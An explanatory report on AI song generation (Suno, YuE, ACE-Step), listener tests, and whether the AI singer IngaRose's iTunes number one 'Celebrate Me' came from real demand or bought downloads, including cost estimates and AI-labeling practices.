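| Build a song on a hummed tune or a demo | Upload Audio, Covers | Yes |
| Make a song longer or give it a new ending | Extend | Yes |
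| Redo one passage, with new words if needed | Replace Section | Yes |
| Split a song into as many as 12 stems | Stem Extraction | Yes |
| Reuse the singer of an earlier song | Personas | Yes |
| Use a recording of your own voice | Voices | Yes, for five days |
| Change one word and keep everything else | Version 6 | No |

Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, announced the single-word edits in September, in *Introducing v6* (2026). Before then, users could remake a passage of 10 to 30 seconds with Replace Section and choose between two new versions. The maker of "Celebrate Me" probably used version 5 or an earlier one, because a song usually must reach a distributor days before its release.

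Suno produces a song as one audio file containing all the music and words, according to its help page *Can I change the voice or lyrics in my song?* An early help page, *Can I separate the vocals and instruments from my songs?*, explains that the stem tool then splits the finished song into stems, or separate vocal and instrumental tracks. A vocal stem from Suno is therefore not evidence that anyone recorded a vocal. Some newer systems generate the voice and backing as separate stems from the start, including the model described in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026).

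### What Suno has disclosed

Shulman described how Suno makes a song in a May 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. If a user types only an idea, language models like those behind chatbots write the lyrics and expand the requested style into a fuller set of cues. Suno's own model then turns the lyrics and cues into sound. It has no separate parts for voices and instruments and no built-in list of notes. Shulman reasoned that a model limited to the 12 notes of Western music would never produce any others.

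The music model is autoregressive, meaning it builds a song from beginning to end and bases each small piece on the pieces before it. Shulman also described Suno's models as "pretty small", which helps them return songs quickly. The company trains the models further on users' preferences between songs.

In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), Shulman confirmed that Suno uses transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. He said the team had also spent a lot of time working out how to "tokenize" audio, or turn it into a sequence of symbols. In the podcast, Shulman said that Suno models music as a plain sound wave, measured 48,000 times a second. That seems to conflict with using tokens, but he also credited Suno's early progress to compressing audio very efficiently. Most likely, the system starts from the raw wave, without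 any musical notation, and compresses it into tokens that the model predicts.

Suno has not published the size of its models, its compression method or how many tokens it uses per second of music. It's also unclear whether another model cleans up the sound at the end. Published systems show how each step can work, but Suno's versions may differ.

### Compressing the sound

A three-minute song recorded at 48,000 measurements a second contains 8.64 million numbers, or twice that in stereo. Predicting them one at a time would take too long, so song generators first compress the audio with a program called a codec.

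*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022) introduced EnCodec, a codec from Facebook's parent company, Meta. EnCodec has three parts:

- The encoder turns each second of audio into 75 frames. At 24,000 measurements a second, one frame covers 320 of them.
- The quantizer replaces each frame with a few entries from fixed lists, known as codebooks.
- The decoder turns those entries back into sound.

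*EnCodecMAE* (2023) describes how the quantizer uses each codebook to reduce the error left by the one before. A real frame holds 128 numbers, but suppose it held only one, 7.30. If the closest entry in the first codebook is 7, the error is 0.30. If the closest entry to that error in the second codebook is 0.25, an error of 0.05 is left for the third codebook to reduce. Each chosen entry's position in its codebook is a token, so eight codebooks give eight tokens per frame. With 1,024 entries in each codebook, a token takes 10 bits and a second of sound takes 6,000, compared with 384,000 at the usual 16 bits per measurement.

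Suno used this codec in Bark, an open model it released in April 2023 that turns text into speech and other sounds. Suno's *Model Card* (2023) describes three small transformers that work in sequence. The first turns text into "semantic" tokens, which encode the content of the audio. The second turns those into tokens from EnCodec's first two codebooks, and the third turns these into tokens from all eight. According to Suno's introduction to the project (2023), users could encourage Bark to sing by putting musical-note symbols around the words, but a single run worked well for only about 13 seconds of audio.

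Bark was not an early version of Suno's song generator, and the same introduction directs people who want music to the company's separate models. But Bark shows that Suno had built a next-token system on codec tokens by 2023, which makes it more likely that its song models work similarly. Shulman recalled that Suno's earliest music clips lasted about 12.5 seconds, close to Bark's limit.

Some other systems represent each frame as a list of decimal numbers, called a continuous latent, and generate those numbers directly instead of using codebooks.

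### Predicting the next token

A next-token model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the lyrics, the style and all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole song is the product of these steps:

p(song) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model trains on real recordings by predicting each next token. At each step, it receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. Nobody has to program rules about harmony or breathing, because a model that captures such patterns predicts the next token better.

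To make a new song, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The random choice is probably why Suno can return two different songs for the same request.

YuE is a well-documented open example, released in January 2025 by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and a group called MAP. According to *YuE* (2025), the largest version has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can generate songs up to five minutes long. The software chooses only among the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which avoids very strange sounds. To make the song follow the user's prompt more closely, it also compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. It multiplies the difference by 1.5 in the first section of a song and by 1.2 afterwards to allow more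 variety.

### Removing noise

Diffusion models turn random noise into music step by step. They usually work on a long stretch of continuous latents at once, so they don't have to finish the first verse before starting the second.

*ACE-Step* (2025) describes an open song generator that uses a form of diffusion training called flow matching. In a simple version, training mixes a real recording with noise:

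mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × music

Here t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the clean recording. The model receives the mixture, the value of t, the lyrics and the style, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the music. Its penalty is the squared error:

penalty = (predicted direction − (music − noise))²

Suppose one number in the recording is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway between them, the mixture is 0.2, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. To generate a song, the software starts at −0.4 and moves in the predicted direction. With perfect predictions, two half-steps of 0.6 would take it to 0.2 and then to 0.8. But many songs could fit the same noise and lyrics, so early predictions are rough averages and the software needs more, smaller steps.

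Shulman gave Amplify Partners a "cartoon version" of the trade-off, in which autoregression might make beautiful music that sounds poorly recorded, while diffusion makes slightly boring elevator music that sounds great. Suno chose autoregression because it wanted full songs that tell a story, even though its competitors' audio was crisper for a long time. This is one company's explanation of its own choice, and Shulman acknowledged that the theory behind it is thin.

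Newer systems often combine the two methods. ACE-Step 1.5 uses a language model to write a structured plan for the song and a diffusion model to produce the audio, according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026). Separate components feed in the lyrics, the style description and any reference recording the user supplies.

### Matching the words to the tune

Singers stretch vowels, shorten consonants and spread one syllable over several notes, so the timing of sung words is hard to predict from text. A model has to learn this timing from recordings with matching lyrics, and such recordings are scarce. The YuE team collected 650,000 hours of music from the internet, but only about a tenth had usable lyrics. The team checked more than a hundred passages by hand and found that about 80% matched their lyrics.

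They made up for this by also training the model on 70,000 hours of transcribed speech. The model did not follow the lyrics when the training data had too little speech, but too much speech made it sing worse, even though it rapped well.

Loud instruments can also drown out the words when a song is compressed. The team ran speech-recognition software on 1,000 songs before and after compression and counted the extra mistakes. Metal lost the most words, followed by pop and then hip-hop, and vocals on their own lost fewer than full mixes. YuE therefore predicts two tokens for each moment of a song, first one for the voice and then one for the backing.

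If Shulman's description is complete, Suno instead models the voice and instruments as one sound. The YuE results suggest that this is harder to do well. Suno may have managed it with a better codec or more training data, but it has published nothing that would show whether it did.

ACE-Step uses two existing models as guides during training, one trained on music and one on speech in many languages. Its developers report that this improves both the style of the songs and how well they match the lyrics.

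Even good systems get some words wrong. *LeVo 2* (2026) reports that the lowest error rate among the open systems it tested was 8.55% of phonemes (the sounds that make up words), or about one in twelve. Errors in the automatic transcription of singing may inflate such figures.

### Why a whole song is hard

At EnCodec's 75 frames a second and eight tokens a frame, every second of music needs 600 tokens.

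| Recording | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 13-second clip, all eight codebooks | 13 × 75 × 8 | 7,800 |
| Three-minute song, all eight codebooks | 180 × 75 × 8 | 108,000 |
| Three-minute song, first stage of YuE | 180 × 50 × 2 | 18,000 |

A chorus should return with the same melody, even if other details change. If the first chorus starts at 0:45 and the second at 1:45, their openings are 36,000 tokens apart. To repeat the melody, a model that predicted all the tokens in one long sequence would have to pick out the relevant earlier tokens from all the others.

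Generating a song of 108,000 tokens would also take a lot of computing power. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Each pass through the attention mechanism, which makes these comparisons, would require about 5.8 billion of them, roughly 190 times as many as for a 13-second clip.

Even with more computing power, a model can stop following the lyrics. When the YuE team put all the lyrics at the start, the model followed them less and less as the song went on. The decline began after about 3,000 tokens, and beyond 6,000 the model no longer followed the lyrics at all, even though the team had trained it on sequences of 16,000. YuE uses 100 tokens for each second of voice and backing together, so the decline began about 30 seconds into the music and was complete after a minute. Training on gradually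 longer recordings didn't fix the problem.

To solve this, the team split songs into sections such as verses and choruses, an average of 14 per song, and placed each section's lyrics directly before its audio. When the model finishes a verse, the software inserts the label and words of the next section, and the model continues. This keeps the words for the final chorus close to their music, and the model can still use the earlier choruses as a guide to the melody.

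YuE also reduces the number of tokens that its main model has to predict. That model produces only the tokens from the first codebook, which capture the melody and the words. A smaller model then adds the finer detail. Its developers trained it on six-second pieces, since it can fill in the texture of a sound without planning the whole song. Finally, a decoder turns the tokens into audio and another program raises the quality to 44,100 measurements a second, the CD standard. (These last steps can leave faint traces in the sound, which some detection software looks for.)

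Diffusion systems avoid the long token sequence but still follow the lyrics less accurately over longer stretches. In a listening test reported in *SongCraft* (2026), a 90-second version of ACE-Step scored higher than a 30-second version for melody and for harmony between voice and instruments, but lower for following the lyrics.

Suno can generate whole songs. According to its updates, an early version 3 was limited to two minutes and version 3.5 to four, and Suno's *Making Music* now gives a maximum of eight minutes before any extension. Suno may generate songs in sections, use fewer tokens or both, but it hasn't said.

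### How an AI artist keeps the same voice

By default, a song generator may give every song a different singer. Tom's Guide's *Suno launches Personas* called this a big problem with AI music tools, because two tracks rarely sounded like the same artist, even with the same genre and detailed instructions.

Suno's Personas feature was designed to fix this. The user picks a song with a good voice, saves its vocals and style under a name, and applies them to new lyrics. The Tom's Guide reviewer found the early results inconsistent. But Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the hip-hop producer Timbaland was using the feature to build an AI artist named TaTa. Timbaland uploaded demos, Suno reworked them, and people were to write the lyrics.

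The newer Voices feature can start from a real person's voice. The user uploads some singing and reads out a random phrase so that Suno can check that the two voices match, as Shulman explained in *Suno v5.5* (2026). Users can also still create a voice from a song in their library, as they did with Personas, according to Suno's *Voices FAQ*. The maker of IngaRose therefore needed only one song with a suitable voice to create a reusable singer, though it is unknown whether they did this. They could also have described the same kind of voice each time and discarded the songs that didn't fit.

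YuE shows how a saved voice can work. The software places 20 to 40 seconds of an existing recording before the new song's tokens, and the model continues with similar characteristics. In one example, it turned a Japanese pop song into an English one with the same singer. YuE's training included these reference recordings only near the end, because the model tended to copy them instead of composing something new when they were introduced earlier. In ACE-Step 1.5, a separate component instead extracts the character of the sound from the reference and passes it to the diffusion model. Suno could be using either method, or something else.

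### How do listeners rate the results?

Recent listening tests generally put Suno near the top, but other systems have been catching up. Four comparisons from 2026 involved human listeners:

- In May, *Shao* (2026) reported blind comparisons between pairs of songs from eight systems. Shao, a new open model, came fourth with a rating of 1,511, behind Suno's versions 5 and 4.5 and Mureka v8, a commercial rival. LeVo, an older open model, scored 1,173. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means listeners would prefer Shao's song to LeVo's about 87% of the time.
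- In June, LeVo 2's developers found that Suno v5 and Mureka v8 still led on many measures. Their own model scored 6.12 for melody, 6.42 for arrangement and 6.11 for structure, and it beat MiniMax Music 2.5+, another commercial system, on every measure that listeners rated.
- In July, *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) reported that professional raters in blind tests preferred Qwen-Music to Suno v5. Against version 5.5, the report describes it only as "competitive".
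- In September, SongCraft received an average of 4.40 from music professionals across six measures. Its score for following the lyrics was 4.21, against 2.43 for DiffRhythm, an earlier open system.

Each of these tests was run by a competing system's developers, who had an interest in the outcome and chose which rivals to include. Scores from different tests aren't comparable, because the listeners, songs and scales differ.

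Listening tests can be very small. *SketchSong* (2026) had five experts and ten amateurs each rate ten cases, for a total of 150 sets of ratings. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) collected about 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people, covering 12 models and 6,000 generated songs. If the comparisons were evenly spread, each pair of models received about 227, enough to measure a preference to within roughly seven percentage points. But it dates from June 2025, before several of the systems in the 2026 tests existed.

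Automatic scoring is cheaper than human rating, but the results can differ. The WanSong report's automatic scores put Suno v5 ahead of v5.5 on all six measures, including 7.25 against 7.13 for vocals, but the Qwen-Music raters seem to have found v5.5 harder to beat. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) takes a more promising approach, using an independent leaderboard based on blind comparisons by listeners.

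Even a well-run test may not predict which software people will enjoy using. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno might measure a 10% or 15% preference for a new model, but that this didn't necessarily match how much users liked it or how fast the product grew.

The tests are also a poor guide to the quality of the best songs, because a person making music with Suno can throw away the failures. If only one version in twenty is good enough to release, someone who makes 40 versions has about an 87% chance of getting at least one good one. Making 40 versions takes four days at ten free songs a day.

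## Did listeners buy the song, or was the chart manipulated?

Ordinary listeners probably bought most of the downloads that took "Celebrate Me" to number one. The song had enough of a following to account for the sales, and nobody has published evidence of bulk buying. But reaching the top of the US chart costs so little that one person could have paid for it, so chart manipulation, meaning buying downloads to raise a song's position rather than to hear it, is still possible.

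### The case for manipulation

Friedman made the accusation on 16 April in an article with "iTunes Gamed Again" in its headline. The article has no information about who bought the song or how many copies they bought. Most of it is about IngaRose not existing, so by "gamed" he may have meant only that an invented singer had reached number one.

Two weeks earlier, Friedman (2026) had wondered in *Fake Singer Eddie Dalton's 4th Single Hits iTunes Top 3* whether iTunes was "being conned", because Dalton's songs were selling without "any traction from streaming at all". The same argument applies to "Celebrate Me", which led the sales chart without any reported place on the big streaming charts.

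Some people were also suspicious because IngaRose had five songs in the US top 100 at once, which usually happens only when a star releases a new album. But people who like one song by an unfamiliar singer often buy a few more, and the lower places on the chart need far fewer sales than the top. Somebody who only wanted a number one would have had little reason to buy the other four.

A label could plausibly buy downloads of its own song for publicity. It would lose only the store's cut of the purchases. Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate* calls this "a marketing expense", which the resulting newspaper articles might make worthwhile. IngaRose gained about 23,000 Instagram followers in the week of the headlines, though some of them would have come from TikTok anyway.

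Human musicians have the same motive to manipulate charts. Michigan Public (2025) described following the Billboard charts closely as watching "a series of master classes in chart manipulation" by artists and labels. So IngaRose being an AI artist adds little evidence that the iTunes chart was manipulated.

### The case for real demand

"Celebrate Me" didn't need many of its listeners to buy it. A thousand downloads is one for every 940 of IngaRose's monthly listeners on Spotify, or one for every 300 of the TikTok videos that reportedly used the song. Even 14,000 US downloads, the top of the plausible range for the week around the peak, would be equal to only 1.5% of the monthly listeners. (That comparison is generous to the song, because many of those listeners live outside the United States.)

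Most of IngaRose's Instagram followers arrived before the headlines, which also suggests real demand. Lindsay was still calling the song a viral hit in August, when a chart position bought in April would have been forgotten.

This table compares the main facts with what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Fact | If listeners bought the song | If somebody bought the position | Which it favors |
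|---|---|---|---|
| Number one for only a day or two | Normal for a viral song when a star releases a new single | Normal if the money was for a headline | Neither |
| Five songs in the US top 100 | New fans bought several songs | The buyer spread money over several songs, at extra cost | Neither |
| No reported place on streaming charts | A little surprising | Expected | Manipulation, weakly |
| 300,000 TikTok videos | Expected | Needs a second campaign, or a song that was already popular | Real demand |
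| Nearly a million monthly Spotify listeners | Expected | Needs fake streams as well, or a song that was already popular | Real demand |
| Number ones in five countries | Expected, because TikTok videos cross borders | Needs accounts and payment methods in five countries | Real demand, if the reports are right |

The last row matters because Apple ties each customer account to one country's store. But it isn't decisive, because a song needs few sales to rank high in the smaller stores, and the claims about the four countries outside the US may all come from one report.

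Both explanations could be true. Somebody might have added a few hundred purchases to a song that was already selling well, and nothing public would reveal it. This seems more likely than a number one made entirely of fake purchases, because fake purchases alone would not explain the TikTok videos or the Spotify audience.

### Eddie Dalton

Dalton is the closest comparison, and sales figures exist for his songs. According to Showbiz411's *AI Generated Singer — Not a Real Person — "Eddie Dalton" Hits Number 1* (2026), on 27 March he had the number one song on iTunes and two more in the top 10. "Another Day Old" then stayed at number one for almost a week. The Washington Times (2026) found Dalton on iTunes charts in Britain, Australia, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands.

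ARY News' *Eddie Dalton* cites Luminate figures of about 6,900 sales and 525,000 streams in a single week for the three songs that reached the top 10. Other outlets describe the sales figure differently. Defender Network's *AI singer Eddie Dalton sparks debate in music industry standards* connects it to eleven charting songs and a number three album, and Gadget Review gives it as the sales of Dalton's entire catalog "since inception". ARY News' version is the most specific and probably the closest to what Luminate reported.

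The claim about eleven songs is less certain. Friedman, who was watching the chart at the time, said they were in the iTunes top 100. ARY News reported that they were in the top 100 for blues, a much easier list to enter. Friedman is the better witness, but he didn't list the songs, and no saved copy of the chart has been found.

Half a million streams in a week is modest, but it is a lot more than no traction at all. Comparing streams with sales is more informative:

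| Music | Downloads | Streams | Streams per download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Springsteen, "Streets of Minneapolis" (first two days) | 16,000 | 678,000 | 42 |
| Eddie Dalton, three songs (one week) | 6,900 | 525,000 | 76 |
| Ella Langley, "Choosin' Texas" (typical week) | about 7,000 | about 22 million | about 3,100 |

Dalton's ratio is far lower than Langley's, which is presumably why Friedman was suspicious. But Springsteen's is lower still, and his protest song clearly had a real audience. A low ratio can simply mean that a song's fans still buy downloads, which is quite believable for fans of an old-fashioned soul singer.

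In Britain, "Another Day Old" reached number two on the Official Singles Sales Chart, which excludes streams. Complete Music Update found that the song wasn't in the top 100 of the main singles chart that week, though some newspapers confused the two charts. "Another Day Old" had 1.73 million Spotify streams worldwide. The song at number two on the main chart, Bella Kay's "iloveitiloveitiloveit", had 4.1 million in Britain alone that week.

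Complete Music Update also put Dalton's Spotify audience at nearly 485,000 monthly listeners. Amante, in *The ghost at the top of the charts*, put it at about two million and attributed that mainly to Spotify's own playlists. The two counts may come from different dates, but the lower one fits better with the 1.73 million total plays of Dalton's most popular song.

Complete Music Update said somebody had "possibly" gamed the British chart but offered no evidence. Dallas Little defended the project and denied misleading people in a statement to Showbiz411 on 31 March, the day before Friedman raised the idea of a con. Little has made no known statement about that idea since.

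### Breaking Rust and "Tell Me, How is Heaven?"

"Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025, and most articles about it report sales of 3,000 copies. The source of that figure is unclear. Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) attributes it to estimates by industry observers, and Taste of Country introduces it with "apparently". Radio Facts' *AI-Driven Tracks Reshape Country Music's Digital Sales Landscape* converts it into about $3,000 of revenue.

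Particle.news' *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales* instead gives a figure of roughly 2,500 downloads. Particle.news is an aggregator, so the figure is second-hand, but it is credited to Luminate, the company that counts the sales. The two totals work out at about 360 to 430 copies a day.

Taste of Country's reviewer wrote that anyone "with a small line of credit" could reach number one on that chart. The same article called fan interest in Breaking Rust "very real", based on Google searches, and other evidence supports this. *AI-generated track hits number one in Billboard US singles chart* (Townsend, 2025) reported that "Walk My Walk" had over three million Spotify streams in less than a month and featured in more than 150,000 TikTok videos. Breaking Rust's "Livin' on Borrowed Time" was still among the five most-streamed AI songs in the first half of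 2026, long after any benefit from buying a chart position in November would have worn off.

Xania Monet's success is even harder to attribute to bulk buying. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" led Billboard's R&B download chart and also reached number 30 on a radio chart, according to 92Q's *AI Artist Makes Billboard History & Sparks Debate About R&B's Future*. Monet's catalog had more than 44 million US streams by then. Bulk buyers can't make radio stations play a song, and "Celebrate Me" has no known radio chart position.

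"Tell Me, How is Heaven?" is a less clear case. Friedman found it at number one on iTunes on 2 November 2026, under the name May the Lord Studio. The song had come out in July, and by November its video had 2.6 million YouTube views and the singer's Instagram page had 360,000 followers. As in April, Friedman didn't describe any suspicious purchases. (He did warn readers that the act's website was full of malware, which, if true, is a reason to distrust whoever runs it.)

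"Tell Me, How is Heaven?" reached number one in a week when download sales were very low. Michael Jackson's "Thriller" led Billboard's download chart for 30 October to 5 November with only 4,000 copies. If Billboard counted "Tell Me, How is Heaven?" in the normal way, it sold at most 4,000 copies that week, or about 570 a day. The date could also have helped, since the song is about grief and 2 November is All Souls' Day, when many Christians remember the dead. An audience of that size could easily have bought a few hundred copies on such a day.

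Another religious AI song, "Leave the Lamp on, Lord", reached number one on iTunes in July, according to Showbiz411's *AI Archives*. Fans of Christian and country music are relatively likely to buy downloads, so real demand is more plausible for several of these AI hits than for an R&B song like "Celebrate Me".

### What would a US number one cost?

A thousand copies is a fair estimate of what a number one song sells on an ordinary day, but Dalton's sales suggest that the number can be lower. If the 6,900 sales Luminate counted come from the week that "Another Day Old" led iTunes, all three songs together sold about 990 copies a day. If "Another Day Old" accounted for half of them, it led the chart with fewer than 500 copies a day.

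That is surprising, because BTS's "Swim" sold 67,000 downloads in the US between 27 March and 2 April. The likely explanation is that Billboard adds up every version of a song from every store, while iTunes ranks the versions separately. A group whose fans buy several remixes can lead Billboard's chart by a wide margin without leading iTunes. "Swim" was also Billboard's top download in the week to 16 April, with 11,000 copies, so "Celebrate Me" can't have sold more than 11,000 that week.

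The table gives the cost of one day at number one, assuming the buyer pays for every copy and Apple counts them all. The last column assumes the buyer also owns the song and gets back 70% of the price, the usual share after Apple's cut. It leaves out taxes and any distributor's fee.

| Copies needed | At 69 cents | At 99 cents | At $1.29 | Net cost to the song's owner at $1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
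| 500 | $345 | $495 | $645 | about $190 |
| 1,000 | $690 | $990 | $1,290 | about $390 |
| 2,000 | $1,380 | $1,980 | $2,580 | about $770 |

Manipulating the chart would cost even less for a song that already had real buyers. If "Celebrate Me" was selling 700 copies a day and needed 1,000 to reach number one, buying the other 300 would have cost between $207 and $387.

Staying at number one would have been much more expensive. Olivia Rodrigo's "drop dead" sold 31,000 downloads in the week from 17 April, an average of about 4,400 a day. Matching that would have cost roughly $3,100 to $5,700 a day, and probably more on the day of release. Reaching number one worldwide would also have required purchases in many other national stores.

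### Would purchase limits or checks have stopped it?

How hard it would be to buy the top spot depends on how Apple counts repeat purchases, which it hasn't explained. If every copy counts, one customer could buy enough alone. If only one copy per account counts, the buyer needs a thousand accounts with a way to pay, which are harder to get than the money. Paying a thousand people $2 each, plus the price of the song, would bring the day's cost to between $2,690 and $3,290. That is still cheap for worldwide news coverage, but any of those people might reveal the scheme.

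Apple could also find and remove suspicious purchases afterwards. But the chart updates several times a day, so a song might be at the top long enough to get a headline before Apple investigated. Apple is not known to have removed any sales of "Celebrate Me".

Luminate's checks protect Billboard's charts but don't affect Apple's. If Luminate had excluded half of the song's sales, its iTunes position would have stayed the same, and the public probably wouldn't have noticed, because the song has no known Billboard position to lose. Similarly, the compilers of Britain's official charts can exclude fake sales from their own rankings but not from the British iTunes chart. Complete Music Update says artificially boosting downloads is against the rules, yet Dalton's song still appeared at number two on the official sales chart, so the compilers either found nothing wrong with its sales or missed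 a problem.

### Deezer's figure of 85%

People who suspect AI hits of being fake often cite Deezer, a Paris-based streaming service, which says that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer excludes those streams from royalty payments, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of all streams on Deezer, including the fraudulent ones.

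Deezer calculates the percentage by using its own detection software to find fully AI-generated tracks, then working out how many of their plays were fraudulent. Fraudsters usually have bots play a song repeatedly to collect royalties. Outsiders can't check the result because it depends on Deezer's own tests for both AI music and fake plays. "Up to" also suggests a peak rather than an average for the year.

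The 85% figure is a share of plays, not songs, so it doesn't mean that any particular AI song has an 85% chance of being a fraud. Suppose a service has 1,000 AI songs. If 990 of them get ten real plays each and bots play the other ten 5,610 times each, 85% of plays are fake, but 99% of the songs have no fake plays.

Deezer's finding is an even worse guide to downloads, because fake streams earn a song's owner a share of the royalty pool, while fake downloads lose money on every sale. Streaming fraud would also have produced too many streams, and the complaint about "Celebrate Me" is that it had too few for a number one. The finding does weaken one part of the case for real demand, since bots could have inflated IngaRose's monthly listeners on Spotify. Nobody has produced evidence that they did, and bots on Spotify wouldn't explain the TikTok videos.

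### Which records would settle it?

Apple's purchase records for 10 to 20 April would settle the question almost completely, because they would show how many accounts bought the song, how old those accounts were and how they paid. If thousands of long-standing accounts had bought one copy each, at all hours and spread across regions in proportion to population, the sales would almost certainly be real. Hundreds of copies bought with a few payment cards, or a rush of purchases from new accounts that never bought anything else, would be strong evidence of manipulation.

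Apple is unlikely to publish these records, but whoever runs IngaRose could release their own sales figures. Apple gives musicians their purchase counts, and distributors send labels sales reports. Daily totals by country would show whether sales rose gradually with the TikTok videos or jumped just before the song reached number one. The totals wouldn't identify the buyers, and a seller accused of cheating would need to have the figures independently checked.

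Luminate's daily US sales figures would be more trustworthy because they come from outside the project. A breakdown by store and region could reveal an unlikely cluster, such as half of US sales coming from one city, but it might miss a careful buyer who used accounts all over the country.

Of these records, only Kworb's archived charts are public. They could confirm the four number ones outside the US and show whether the song climbed over two weeks or reached the top overnight, but they can't show who paid.

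## Could buyers tell that the song was AI-generated?

Most people who bought "Celebrate Me" in April 2026 probably couldn't tell that the vocals were AI-generated, unless they had read IngaRose's Instagram profile or a news story. Apple showed buyers no AI labels at the time, and listening tests suggest that most people can't reliably recognise a Suno song by ear. Detection software could very probably have identified the song as AI-generated from the audio alone, but Apple didn't use such software to inform buyers.

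### What a buyer saw in April

IngaRose's Instagram profile included the credit "Stems & arrangement refined using Suno," which reveals an AI singer only to people who know what Suno does. Anyone else could easily have taken it for a mixing program. The account had 228,000 followers, while IngaRose had 942,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, so at least three quarters of those listeners did not follow the account and would have had to come across the credit some other way.

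About six weeks earlier, Apple had started letting record labels and distributors disclose the use of AI by attaching "Transparency Tags" to a recording, its composition, its artwork or its video, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music Rolling Out Disclosure Tags for AI-Made Songs* (2026). The tags were optional, and Apple assumed that untagged music contained no AI. Buyers couldn't see the tags, which until at least August appeared only in the feed that labels and distributors use to deliver music to Apple, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks*.

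Apple, Myers Music and the distributor would know whether "Celebrate Me" carried a tag, but none of them has said. It probably didn't, because the tagging system was less than four weeks old when the song came out and leaving off the tag broke no rule. But the project openly credited Suno on Instagram, so the distributor may have passed that information on.

Spotify began testing AI credits in April, but only for artists who had disclosed using AI through a label or distributor, as Music Business Worldwide reported. There is no known report of such a credit on "Celebrate Me". Spotify also introduced a verification badge that month and excluded AI personas from it. A missing badge would have been a very weak clue, since many human musicians presumably didn't have one yet either.

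No known report mentions an AI label on the TikTok videos, where many buyers probably first heard the song. Some later buyers would have learned from the headlines of 16 and 17 April that it was AI-generated, but the song was already at number one by then.

### The survey in which 97% failed

Articles about AI music often repeat that 97% of people can't tell it from human music, a figure from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer. According to Deezer (2025), Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults online between 6 and 10 October 2025 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants heard two AI songs and one human-made song and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. All three clips were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners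 can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

Deezer didn't specify what counted as failing. Its description suggests that people had to classify all three songs correctly, so someone who got two right would still fail. The Independent described the 97% as people who failed to pick the human song. Someone guessing would have a different chance of failing under each rule.

| Rule | Would pass by guessing | Would fail by guessing |
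|---|---|---|
| Classify all three songs correctly | ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pick the one human song | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Deezer's reported result | 3% | 97% |

If participants had to classify all three songs correctly to pass, even fairly good listeners would often fail. Someone who classifies each song correctly 80% of the time would pass only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). So the survey doesn't show that 97% of people have no ability to recognise AI music.

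But 3% is also well below the 12.5% that coin tossing would produce, so people weren't simply guessing. If each answer was independent and equally likely to be right, a 3% pass rate implies that people were right about 31% of the time, most likely because many of them mistook convincing AI songs for human ones. Anyone who called all three songs human would have failed, despite being right about one. The sound of a 1970 recording may also have confused people, and a "don't know" option, if there was one, would have lowered the pass rate further.

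Deezer's announcement doesn't include scores for each song, which would help in interpreting the result. Although the sample was large, all 9,000 people judged the same three clips, and other songs might have given a very different result. Deezer also sells detection software, so it had an interest in reporting a striking number.

### Tests with more songs

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired AI songs that users had shared on a Reddit forum about Suno with songs by independent musicians from a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. Each participant heard two random pairs and two pairs closely matched in genre and sound. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, but participants could answer that one song was AI, that both were, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell.

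The researchers used a fifth pair to identify people who weren't paying attention. It consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose lyrics said it wasn't human. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept 308, who gave 1,232 answers about the other four pairs.

| Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 53%, no better than chance |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, songs with lyrics only | 75% |

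These percentages appear to cover only the 57% of answers in which somebody chose one of the two songs. The other answers were all wrong, so only about a third of the total were right.

Most buyers of "Celebrate Me" would probably have done worse than these participants, who knew that AI might be involved and had a second song for comparison. The songs in the test were also at least a year older than "Celebrate Me", and Suno has improved since then.

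Participants who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who had less than a year's experience. Those who knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't. Older participants did worse. In their comments, people mentioned the vocals and lyrics most often. Kristin Robinson, the Billboard journalist, told Science Friday that the big giveaway for her is a slight scratchiness in the sound, but that people listening on an iPhone speaker are easy to fool. Many people who heard "Celebrate Me" on TikTok would have been listening that way.

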